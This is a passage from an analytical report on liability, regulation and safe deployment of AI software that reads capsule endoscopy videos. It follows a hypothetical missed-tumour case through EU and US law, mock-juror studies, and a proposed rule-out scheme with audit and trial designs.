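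A hospital could break these rules even if its gastroenterologist did everything that seemed reasonable. If it scheduled 126 examinations in a day, the number that reviewers calculated from ARTIC's reading times, the gastroenterologist would be competent to open a full video but would have no time to do it. The hospital could then hardly claim to provide the required "support". A fully automated read has no individual reader, so these duties would fall on whoever runs the service. The hospital would need to name someone with real power to suspend it.

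Article 26 also requires the hospital to keep the system's automatic logs for a suitable period of at least six months. Maria bled after fourteen months. If the hospital had deleted the log after six, she might have no record of the software's scores or of whether anyone had opened the rest of the video. It is unclear whether the Act requires a log of the images a clinician opens, or only of what the software did. Because a tumour can grow slowly, hospitals have good reason to keep both records for years.

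### Suing the manufacturer under the new directive

Breaking the AI Act can lead to fines, but it gives Maria no direct right to compensation. She would seek that under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, without proof of fault. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software.

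The new directive expressly counts software as a product. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which could matter for a program like SEE-AI. A hospital may also become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. If Maria's hospital had added its own rule to a reading aid to issue normal reports automatically, the hospital would have changed the product's purpose and increased the risk, and it might have to answer for the software as if it had made it.

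Maria would still have to prove that the software was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety people are entitled to expect. A court must take into account the instructions, the reasonably foreseeable ways of using the product and, for a product whose very purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to fulfil that purpose. One missed tumour does not by itself prove a defect. If the manufacturer truthfully stated that its aid misses 2% of patients with lesions, Maria may be one of the 2%. She would have a stronger case if the software missed tumours far more often than other lesions and the manufacturer had not disclosed this.

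A court could reasonably find a fully automated reader defective for missing a lesion but not find an aid defective for the same miss, even if their algorithms were identical. People can expect a clinician to back up an aid, whereas a product that issues the final result is presented as sufficient on its own.

The directive makes the evidence easier to obtain. If Maria shows that her claim is plausible, the manufacturer must disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, such as test results for tumours. The court must presume that the software was defective if:

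- the manufacturer does not disclose this evidence;
- the software breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage she suffered; or
- she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage, for example because the software processed only half of her video.

The second condition links Maria's claim to the AI Act, because she could argue that software without effective human oversight breaks Article 14. A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and she would then need to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, was likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

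She would also have to prove that the miss harmed her. Because the software did not cause the tumour, she would have to show what an earlier diagnosis would have changed. If surgeons could have removed the tumour fourteen months earlier, she would have avoided at least the severe bleed. If the disease were incurable, the effect of an earlier diagnosis might be much less clear.

The manufacturer of the selected-image product would have only a limited defence in blaming the gastroenterologist, who ignored an instruction to watch the full video. If readers predictably stop after the selected images, doing so is a reasonably foreseeable use. Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the damage also does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. If the court finds that a defect and the clinician's carelessness together caused €200,000 of damage, the manufacturer owes Maria the full €200,000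 and may then try to recover a share from the hospital under national law. No agreement with the hospital can limit the manufacturer's liability towards her.

National law still governs claims against the clinician and the hospital. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain that German courts appoint independent medical experts and rely heavily on them. In Maria's case, such an expert would have to say whether a competent gastroenterologist could have signed the report after viewing only the selected images. In ARTIC, ProScan left out only two of 364 lesions, which supports the gastroenterologist, but instructions to watch the whole video would support Maria.

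### The GDPR and decisions without a human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A normal result that ends the search for a source of bleeding seems to have a significant enough effect, although someone could argue that the result is only information and the family doctor makes the decision.

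If Article 22 applies, the hospital needs an exception, which for health data essentially means the patient's explicit consent or a law that permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. The hospital must also safeguard her rights, and if it relies on consent, this includes letting her obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Consent is valid only if she can refuse it freely, so the hospital would have to offer a reading by a clinician to anyone who refused, which it could hardly do if it had adopted full automation because it had no readers left.

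Selected-image reading probably falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, because the gastroenterologist who signs the report has examined 1,200 images and could have diagnosed a lesion in any of them. This is less certain when the software selects no images and the clinician merely signs. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on it. A court might apply the same reasoning when a clinician signs a normal report solely because the software selected no images.

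### Malpractice and product liability in the United States

In an American malpractice case, Maria would have to prove that the gastroenterologist owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. Juries usually decide such cases after hearing experts hired by each side. She could also sue the hospital, which is generally liable for its employees' negligence and, in many states, for its own carelessness in staffing or choosing equipment.

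The US labels make clinicians responsible for assessing the whole video. Labels do not legally bind doctors, and FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine, but courts commonly admit labels as evidence of what careful practice requires. The patient's lawyer would therefore ask the gastroenterologist to explain to the jury why four minutes had been enough. According to ACP Gastroenterology (2025), a World Endoscopy Organization panel likewise concluded that physicians must use AI within accepted practice and follow the manufacturer's guidance.

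The gastroenterologist could reply that the label lets doctors judge when a full review is "clinically appropriate", and that experts in the trial saw only the selected images. This defence should get stronger as selected-image reading becomes common, because the standard of care partly reflects what competent colleagues do. It would be weaker in Maria's case than in many others, because her unexplained anaemia was a reason to keep looking.

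The label also helps the manufacturer. Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and patients usually allege a faulty design or an inadequate warning. Courts have disagreed about whether software on its own is a product. Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, which most states accept, the maker of a medical product generally must warn the doctor, not the patient. The manufacturer of a reading aid can point out that it told the doctor to watch the full video. Maria could answer that a design that hides 96% of the images encourages readers to ignore the warning, and the court would decide how much weight to give that argument.

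A fully automated reader would remove this defence, because it would produce its result without a clinician, but it could give the manufacturer another. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law bars most state claims against devices with premarket approval unless the manufacturer broke FDA requirements. *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) had left most claims open against devices cleared through the less demanding 510(k) route. The law is less settled for De Novo devices such as ProScan.

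If FDA required premarket approval for a fully automated reader, Maria could have no clinician to blame and a manufacturer largely protected from her claim. That is a strong reason to decide who is liable before such a product goes on sale, perhaps by requiring its manufacturer to accept responsibility for misses, as IDx did for its eye software. El‐Sayed and colleagues also suggest that manufacturers may need dedicated malpractice insurance if capsule software starts approving normal examinations without review.

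### What mock jurors decided

Researchers have used experiments with mock jurors to estimate how juries would treat clinicians who work with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the best-known one in radiology. More than 1,300 members of the public read two invented cases in which a radiologist missed an abnormality, which in one case was a brain bleed. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. One version did not mention AI, while in the others AI either also missed the abnormality or found it, and some of these gave the AI's error rate.

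| Brain bleed case | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned its error rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Jurors were therefore much harsher when the radiologist had disagreed with a correct AI. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suggests that people think of AI as "magic" and become more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn that it makes mistakes. His suggestion explains leniency towards radiologists who reject a flag better than it explains the 33%. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, the error rate jurors saw was the share of the AI's negative results that were wrong. If that share was small, jurors may have concluded that the bleed was hard to see.

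The same group then tested whether the order of reading matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it. That 22-point difference is large, given that the diagnosis and the injury were the same in both cases. For capsule endoscopy, though, reading every examination in full before seeing the AI's result would cancel the time that AI saves.

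Neither experiment closely matches Maria's case. The software missed her lesion, and AJMC (2026) notes that it is unknown whether a double read reduces liability when that happens. The radiologists in the experiments looked at the scan and failed to recognise the bleed, whereas Maria's gastroenterologist never saw the tumour. Jurors might forgive that more easily, or they might be angry that a doctor called a bowel normal after viewing 4% of the video. An experiment with a case like hers would be cheap to run.

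The radiology results are closer to the cases of the seven patients in ARTIC whose lesions were marked with a box that the reader passed over. The saved image with the box would look damning in court. Clinicians who know this may stop dismissing doubtful flags and refer more patients for invasive procedures. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) quotes one of the researchers as warning that this makes healthcare more expensive for everyone.

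Tacconelli and colleagues studied treatment advice rather than missed findings on images. Their analysis covered 1,202 American laypeople, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians, who judged how a hypothetical doctor responded to AI advice on the dose of a cancer drug. When the AI recommended the standard dose, American laypeople rated accepting the advice 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness and rejecting it 4.74. German physicians, acting as court experts, gave ratings of 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting the advice received similar ratings. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) had found the same pattern among 2,000 Americans. A court that relies on medical experts may therefore also be harder on doctors who reject AI advice that agrees with standard practice.

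Unlike these participants, a real jury would hear arguments and deliberate. It would also see the tumour on a screen. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who studied malpractice, on how hard it is to excuse a miss once laypeople can see the abnormality. Hindsight would be especially unfair in a capsule case, because a lawyer could show jurors one image from the original 29,000.

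### Blame for images nobody showed the clinician

Most people think we should blame someone only for what they could have avoided. Maria's gastroenterologist had no sign that eleven images of a tumour existed. Holding the gastroenterologist responsible for missing them looks like punishment for the software's mistake. It also lets the manufacturer sell a product on its speed and then avoid responsibility by relying on an instruction that, if followed, would remove most of the time saved.

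The reply is that the gastroenterologist knew about the roughly 28,000 unseen images and chose to sign the report without viewing them. Deciding how much of a video to watch is a clinical decision, like deciding how many biopsies to take. On this view, the decision was careless only if a competent colleague would have looked further, which depends on how often the software misses such lesions, how serious they are and how well the selected images explain the patient's illness. If so, the gastroenterologist would answer for trusting the software without good reason, rather than for failing to recognise a tumour they never saw.

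This seems the better view, but it assumes that the clinician had a real choice. In many hospitals, managers will have bought the software, set the default display and decided how many videos each reader gets. If the gastroenterologist had four minutes for Maria because that was all the schedule allowed, the hospital made the main decision. In a fully automated read, the hospital and the manufacturer alone decide to rely on the software, and blaming the clinician who ordered the capsule would make little sense.

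Opinion does not yet reflect this. Citeline's *Who is Responsible For AI Gone Wrong?* reports a survey of over 1,000 endoscopy patients, most of whom agreed that hospitals and endoscopists are responsible for mistakes by AI devices. Radiologists are more divided. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for AI errors and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

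Good records would at least show who decided what. *Who's to blame when AI makes a medical error?* (Medical Xpress, 2024) summarises a paper in which gastroenterologists and legal scholars advise physicians to document whether they followed AI recommendations. That advice does not quite cover Maria's case, because the software made no recommendation about the eleven images. Her gastroenterologist would have to record what they viewed and why they stopped there.

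### What to tell the patient

Maria heard that her examination was "normal". She would assume that someone had watched the video. An accurate report could have said that software selected 1,200 of about 29,000 images, that a specialist reviewed those and found no source of bleeding, and that the method occasionally misses lesions. If the reading had been fully automated, the report would have had to say that no clinician had looked at the images.

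The law requires less than this, and the rules are patchy. The AI Act requires deployers to tell people when some stand-alone high-risk systems help make decisions about them, but this duty does not cover medical devices. The GDPR requires a hospital to tell patients about solely automated decisions that fall under Article 22 and to give them meaningful information about the logic involved, so it would probably cover the fully automated version but not ordinary selected-image reading. In Great Britain, where the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive do not apply, the Supreme Court's *Montgomery* decision (2015) requires doctors to discuss material risks and reasonable alternatives. A patient could argue that full-video reading is such an alternative.

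American rules on informed consent vary by state and developed mainly for procedures and treatments, not for how a doctor reads an image. Some states have begun to legislate. A Texas law in force since September 2025 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records that AI creates. The review requirement would be hard to reconcile with a fully automated read.

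Telling patients that nobody watched the whole video does not transfer the risk to them. Maria cannot judge whether a threshold is suitable for small tumours, and agreeing to the use of software does not mean agreeing to careless care. But if she and her family doctor had known, they might have asked for a full reading when her iron tablets ran out and her blood count fell again. The report should tell them which symptoms or test results call for another reading, and whom to contact to have a clinician do it. The hospital has to keep the video to make this possible.

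## A proposal: software clears normal examinations, clinicians read the rest

Rule-out is the most limited form of full automation. A clinician still reads every flagged examination before anyone acts on it, so the new risk falls only on patients whose examinations the software clears.

### Who has proposed it and who objects

ChestLink already works this way for chest X-rays, but nobody seems to have published a detailed rule-out scheme for capsule endoscopy. The closest is a "hypothetical model" in *A Review of Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (Nawab, Athwani and colleagues, 2021), in which software flags the capsule examinations that are probably abnormal so that clinicians read those first. Clinicians still read the others later, so a wrong "normal" label delays a diagnosis but doesn't prevent it. That protection depends on the hospital keeping up with its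 backlog. If low-priority videos wait for months, the effect is close to rule-out, even though nobody decided to adopt it.

Nawab and colleagues oppose going further, writing that relying on AI alone "will not be wise" given the ethical and legal liability for a missed lesion. The 2024 review *Artificial intelligence in capsule endoscopy* is more open to independent reading by software, but calls for prospective studies at several centres first because most of the evidence is retrospective. *PEACE*, a survey of capsule readers, found general enthusiasm for the technology but concluded that readers could not yet rely on it entirely. Mushtaq and colleagues, whose results favoured AI-assisted reading, still recommend AI only as an adjunct with expert oversight.

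The most direct objection comes from Casanova Rimer, Urpí Ferreruela and colleagues (2026), who describe a dispute in *Artificial intelligence and capsule endoscopy* over whether AI should be the first and only reader. They discuss TOP100, a Medtronic function that picks out 100 images from a video. In a study of 111 patients, reading with TOP100 had a sensitivity of 90.48% and a specificity of 100% compared with conventional reading. Those percentages imply that 84 patients had lesions and that TOP100 reading missed eight of them. It gave 35 normal results, nearly a quarter of which were wrong. Casanova Rimer and colleagues conclude that negative or doubtful cases need a conventional second reading, but under rule-out no clinician would read the negative cases.

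However, TOP100 shows 100 images from every video, whatever their scores, while a rule-out program can send a clinician any examination that is not clearly normal. The TOP100 result is a good reason to distrust negative results from selected images, but it is not a test of rule-out.

### What the European society requires

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) has not set a standard for software that reads capsule videos on its own. Its general statement on AI, *Expected value of artificial intelligence in gastrointestinal endoscopy* (Messmann, Bisschops and colleagues, 2022), covers AI-assisted reading. To be acceptable, AI-assisted reading must detect lesions comparably to experienced endoscopists without lengthening the reading time, and should preferably shorten it. "Comparable" means statistically non-inferior, with a margin that suits the clinical situation, but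 the statement gives no figure. Software that helps to judge cleanliness, or whether the capsule reached the colon, must also be comparable to experienced endoscopists.

Messmann and colleagues add that a finding's relevance depends on the patient's history and laboratory results as well as its appearance. A rule-out program that receives only the video could therefore clear a patient whose severe anaemia would have made a clinician look again.

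*Performance measures for small-bowel endoscopy* (Sidhu, Carretero and colleagues, 2025), the society's latest text on capsule reading, allows AI "as an adjunct to conventional capsule reading, where available". In the vote on that sentence, 80.9% agreed, just above the 80% needed. The paper describes the results of ARTIC and another large study as promising, but still calls for trials that use unaltered images and compare AI with standard care.

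One of ESGE's quality measures would conflict with rule-out. Under this measure, clinicians should read at least 90% of a unit's small-bowel capsule examinations at no more than 10 images a second, or 20 when the screen shows several images at once. If software cleared 16% of examinations, clinicians would read at most 84%, and the unit would fail the measure as worded. ESGE probably did not have rule-out in mind when it wrote the measure.

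Sidhu and colleagues also set minimum standards of 80% for adequate bowel preparation and 80% for complete examinations. A hospital that only just met both standards would have inadequate preparation, an incomplete examination or both in 20% to 40% of its videos, depending on how often the two problems occurred together. Rule-out software should leave all of these videos to clinicians, which would reduce the number it could clear.

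### ProScan as a rule-out tool

The bench test in FDA's summary of ProScan gives enough detail to estimate how the proposal would perform. The software classed 35 of 218 patients as normal, two of them wrongly. Under the proposal, 16% of patients would have been cleared without a clinician reading their examinations, and 5.7% of those cleared would have had a missed abnormality. With only two misses, the 5.7% figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 19%).

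A patient who has just received a normal result needs to know how often such results are wrong. Here, about one in 18 was wrong, even though the software missed only 1.6% of the patients with an abnormality.

Clinicians' normal results are also often wrong. In ARTIC, the expert board found relevant lesions in 22 of the 50 patients whom standard readers classed as normal, and in seven of the 35 classed as normal with AI assistance. These figures do not show that the software is better than clinicians, because more of ARTIC's patients had lesions and the two tests used different reference standards. But zero is the wrong benchmark for the 5.7%, since a clinician might also have missed one or both of the patients the software missed.

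Reading the 35 cleared examinations would have taken nearly 20 hours at ARTIC's standard reading time of about 34 minutes each. The hospital would have saved about ten hours of expert time for each patient missed.

That saving almost disappears if the hospital already uses selected-image reading. ProScan had flagged no images in the cleared patients, so rule-out would have spared clinicians little more than signing off.

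Rule-out therefore makes most sense where clinicians read the flagged videos in full. This would be much slower than reading only selected images but safer, because clinicians could still find lesions in those videos that the software had not marked.

The bench set resembles a clinic population only in its rate of abnormalities. In the bench set, 59% of patients had an abnormality, and Sidhu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 86,930 patients with a pooled diagnostic yield of 59.0%. The bench set's patients came from the same pool of institutions as the training data, and FDA does not explain how the developers chose the patients. If the test used samples of images instead of complete videos, ProScan might clear far fewer than 16% in practice. Deep Capsule flagged every patient in its clinical study, so it would have cleared none of them.

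### Where disease is rarer

The table applies ProScan's bench sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 patients in groups with different rates of disease. The last column assumes a full reading takes 34 minutes.

| Share of patients with an abnormality | Patients cleared | Missed abnormalities among them | Share of cleared patients with a missed abnormality | Reading saved per missed patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
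| 79% (as in ARTIC) | 90 | 12 | 13.5% | 4 hours |
| 59% (as in the bench test) | 161 | 9 | 5.7% | 10 hours |
| 50% (ESGE's target for diagnostic yield) | 193 | 8 | 4.0% | 14 hours |
| 30% (ESGE's minimum for diagnostic yield) | 264 | 5 | 1.8% | 32 hours |
| 10% | 335 | 2 | 0.5% | 120 hours |

Where disease is rarer, the software clears more patients and is wrong about fewer of them. Rule-out is therefore a poor fit for current small-bowel capsule patients, because most of them have something to find. It could become more useful if doctors start to use capsules for lower-risk patients. Sidhu and colleagues expect this to happen as the procedure becomes cheaper and safer, and they expect it to lower the overall yield. But the table's figures may be too optimistic for lower-risk patients, because the software may miss a larger share of their lesions, which may be smaller or milder.

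Deep Capsule's bench test, with only eight normal patients, is an extreme case in the other direction. The software classed 17 patients as normal, and 11 of them had lesions.

A published predictive value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of patients were ill. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* gives a pooled negative predictive value of 94.3% for AI in capsule endoscopy, the same as ProScan's in the bench test. Given the review's sensitivity and specificity, that value would require about 30% of patients to be ill, while its positive predictive value of 89.3% would require about 80%. No single group of patients could produce both values, so the pooled figures cannot predict how rule-out would perform.

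### Moving the threshold

With a lower threshold, rule-out software would miss fewer lesions but also clear fewer patients. FDA's summary includes a curve of this trade-off but tabulates results for only one threshold, so the following numbers are invented.

Suppose a higher threshold let the software clear 60 of the 89 healthy patients in the bench set, and also eight of the 129 with an abnormality. It would remove 31% of the reading, compared with 16% at the actual threshold, but nearly 12% of the cleared patients would have a missed abnormality. The hospital would avoid 33 more readings and miss abnormalities in six more patients. It would save about three hours of reading for each additional miss, compared with ten hours per miss at the actual threshold. The risk rises as the software clears more patients because it clears the most obviously normal ones first.

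If a lower threshold cleared 15 healthy patients and nobody with an abnormality, it would remove 7% of the reading with no misses. But 15 patients are too few to show that the setting is safe, because the true share of cleared patients who have an abnormality could still be as high as 18%.

The developers also have to fix the threshold before the test. If they try several on the same patients and report the best one, they will probably overstate how well it works on other patients. Existing products' thresholds are little help because they are designed for a clinician who will check the flags. Miyazono and colleagues ran SEE-AI with a threshold of only 0.1, and it drew so many boxes that almost every examination probably had at least one.

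### How many examinations to audit

Patients with normal results rarely have the further tests that would reveal a miss, so the hospital has to look for misses deliberately. The simplest way is to have clinicians read some of the cleared videos in full.

If the true miss rate among cleared patients is p, the chance of finding no misses in n audited examinations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So if an audit of n examinations finds no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1%, the hospital needs to audit about 300 cleared examinations and find no misses. If the software clears 16% of patients, that takes roughly 1,900 patients, even if clinicians audit every cleared examination. If the audit finds one miss, the hospital needs about 475 cleared examinations, and if it finds two, about 630.

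An audit needs far fewer examinations to show that the software fails than to show that it works. At the bench test's miss rate of 5.7%, an audit would have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss within 51 examinations, and would find about 17 in 300.

Reading 300 cleared videos in full takes about 170 hours, the same time the hospital saved by clearing them, so auditing every cleared examination would save nothing. Auditing one in ten would preserve 90% of the saving, but reaching 300 audited examinations would then take about 19,000 patients. ESGE's usual audit, done yearly or on a sample of at least 100 examinations, is far too small. Only about 16 of those 100 would be cleared examinations, and finding no misses among 16 would still leave an upper limit of 17% on the miss rate, so hospitals would have to pool their results.

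Auditors also miss lesions. Standard readers in ARTIC found 79% of the patients the board called positive. If auditors did equally well, the hospital would need about 380 audited examinations instead of 300, and more if the lesions the software misses are also hard for people to see. Two independent readers per video would help. The hospital should choose the videos at random and mix them into the readers' ordinary lists, because auditors who know the software has cleared a video may expect a healthy bowel.

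An overall miss rate can also hide the most serious misses. Casanova Rimer and colleagues cite error rates in human reading of 0.5% for ulcers, 5.9% for vascular lesions and 18.9% for tumours. Three hundred cleared examinations might include no tumours, so an audit that found no misses would give little assurance about tumours. The developers would need to test tumours separately, using recordings from patients with a confirmed diagnosis. If the software flagged all 60 patients in such a test, it would probably miss fewer than 5% of similar patients.

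### When to investigate and when to switch off

Random audits are too slow to detect a sudden rise in the miss rate. If a hospital performs 1,000 capsule examinations a year and the software clears about 160 of them, auditing one in ten of those cleared means checking 16. If the miss rate among cleared examinations rose to 5%, the hospital would have only a 56% chance of finding at least one miss that year.

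The hospital therefore also needs alerts based on figures it can calculate for every examination, such as the share of patients cleared, the number of flagged images and the share of videos rejected for poor quality. If the software normally clears 16 of 100 patients a month, the number would usually vary between 9 and 23 by chance alone. A month with 30 would justify an investigation. The alert would show that the software or the videos had changed, but not that the software was missing lesions.

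A new camera could change how well the software performs. Nawab and colleagues warn that noise and colour filters differ between devices and change the numbers that the software receives, even when the image looks much the same to a person. A new bowel preparation could also affect performance. Sidhu and colleagues report that simethicone reduces bubbles and improves visibility, and that no single cleansing regimen is standard. After either change, it would be sensible for clinicians to read all examinations until the hospital has retested the software.

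Changes in the patients are harder to notice. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the diagnostic yield in patients with visible bleeding is about 80% if they have the capsule within 48 hours, but about 40% after 14 days. If yield roughly equals the share with disease and ProScan performs as it did in the bench test, about 14% of cleared patients in the early group would have a missed abnormality, compared with about 3% in the late group. Examining patients sooner after a bleed would improve their care but make the software's normal results less reliable.

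The hospital should decide in advance when it will switch the software off. One rule would be to stop after three misses among the first 100 audited examinations. This would stop 93% of programmes with a true miss rate of 5.7%, but only 8% of those with a rate of 1%. The hospital should also pause the software after any missed cancer or missed source of severe bleeding. Switching off would be easier than under full automation because the hospital's clinicians would still be reading 84% of examinations and could probably resume reading the rest.

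### Software updates and FDA's rules

FDA's guidance on "predetermined change control plans", finalised in December 2024, explains how a manufacturer can get advance approval for future changes to AI software. The plan is optional. It should describe the planned changes, set out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. It should also specify the test data and the performance the new version must reach. If FDA authorises the plan and the manufacturer follows it, those changes need no new application. A change outside the plan normally needs one if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

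The planned changes should stay within the device's intended use, so a plan could not turn a reading aid into a rule-out product. For an authorised rule-out product, a plan might cover retraining for a new camera. FDA's summary of ProScan does not describe such a plan.

The guidance does not solve the audit problem. If a hospital has audited 300 examinations without a miss and the manufacturer then updates the software, those audits apply to a version the hospital no longer uses. With frequent updates, the hospital might never collect enough audits of one version. A partial solution would be to keep the audited videos, including all known misses, and run each new version on them before release. The developers should not have access to these videos, because they could tune the software to pass.

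### Four studies that would test rule-out

Some requirements for such studies already exist. FDA's special controls require standalone results and testing at new sites, and ESGE has asked for trials against standard care. Both apply to software that helps clinicians read examinations. The order of the studies below, their sizes and the results that should stop them are inferences from those requirements and the arithmetic above. The 1% limit is an illustration, not an accepted standard.

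| Study | Main endpoint | Reference standard | Result that should stop the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone accuracy on new sites | Share of cleared patients with a relevant lesion | Two experts read every complete video without the software, and a third settles disagreements | The upper limit on the miss rate stays above 1%, or the software clears too few patients to be useful |
| Silent running beside clinicians | The same share, in consecutive patients | The ordinary full reading, plus a second one for every examination the software would clear | The miss rate exceeds the limit, or the software clears incomplete or poorly cleaned examinations |
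| Randomised comparison | Serious disease missed or diagnosed late within a year | The same follow-up in both groups, judged by a panel that doesn't know who was in which | The trial cannot rule out an excess of missed disease larger than the agreed margin |
| Staged use | Miss rate in audits | Full readings of randomly chosen cleared examinations, plus patients' later records | The hospital's switch-off rule applies, or auditing uses up the time saved |

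The developers could do the first study relatively cheaply by using stored videos. They would have to lock the software and its threshold beforehand and include every patient who swallowed a capsule. ProScan would probably fail at its bench setting. The follow-up study that FDA has ordered should give a better idea of how it would perform, because the study's data will be independent of the training set.

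Silent running tests the software on current patients and equipment, including failed recordings that an archive may lack. The clinicians must not see the software's results, because these could influence the readings used to judge it. The clinicians' reports determine each patient's care, so a wrong clearance by the software harms nobody. If the second reading finds a lesion that the first missed, the patient's doctor should hear about it immediately.

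Only the randomised comparison can show whether leaving videos unread harms patients. The number of patients it needs depends heavily on when the researchers randomise. If they randomised everyone at the start, clinicians would still read most examinations in both groups, which would make any difference harder to detect. A better design would run the software on all examinations and randomise only those it clears, with a clinician reading half of them.

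Suppose that 2% of the cleared patients whose videos a clinician reads are found to have serious missed disease within a year. To rule out an increase of more than one percentage point, with an 80% chance of success if there is no real difference, the trial would need about 6,200 cleared patients. At a clearance rate of 16%, finding them would take about 38,000 capsule examinations. Randomising everyone at the start would take about 240,000 patients. The meta-analysis that Sidhu and colleagues cite covered only 86,930 patients from two decades of published studies.

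A margin of two percentage points would cut the number of examinations needed to about 9,600, but would allow the number of patients with missed disease to double. A trial in lower-risk patients could be smaller, because the software would clear more of them. In either case, a random sample of cleared patients from both groups should have another test, such as a scan or enteroscopy, to look for lesions the capsule did not film.

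If the trial succeeded, a few hospitals could start by auditing all of the first 300 cleared examinations and then reduce the audited share in steps. Clinicians should continue to read every video from patients with severe anaemia, continuing bleeding or an inherited risk of tumours. The hospitals should also count the hours they spend on audits, because having two readers audit half of the cleared examinations would take as much time as having one clinician read them all.
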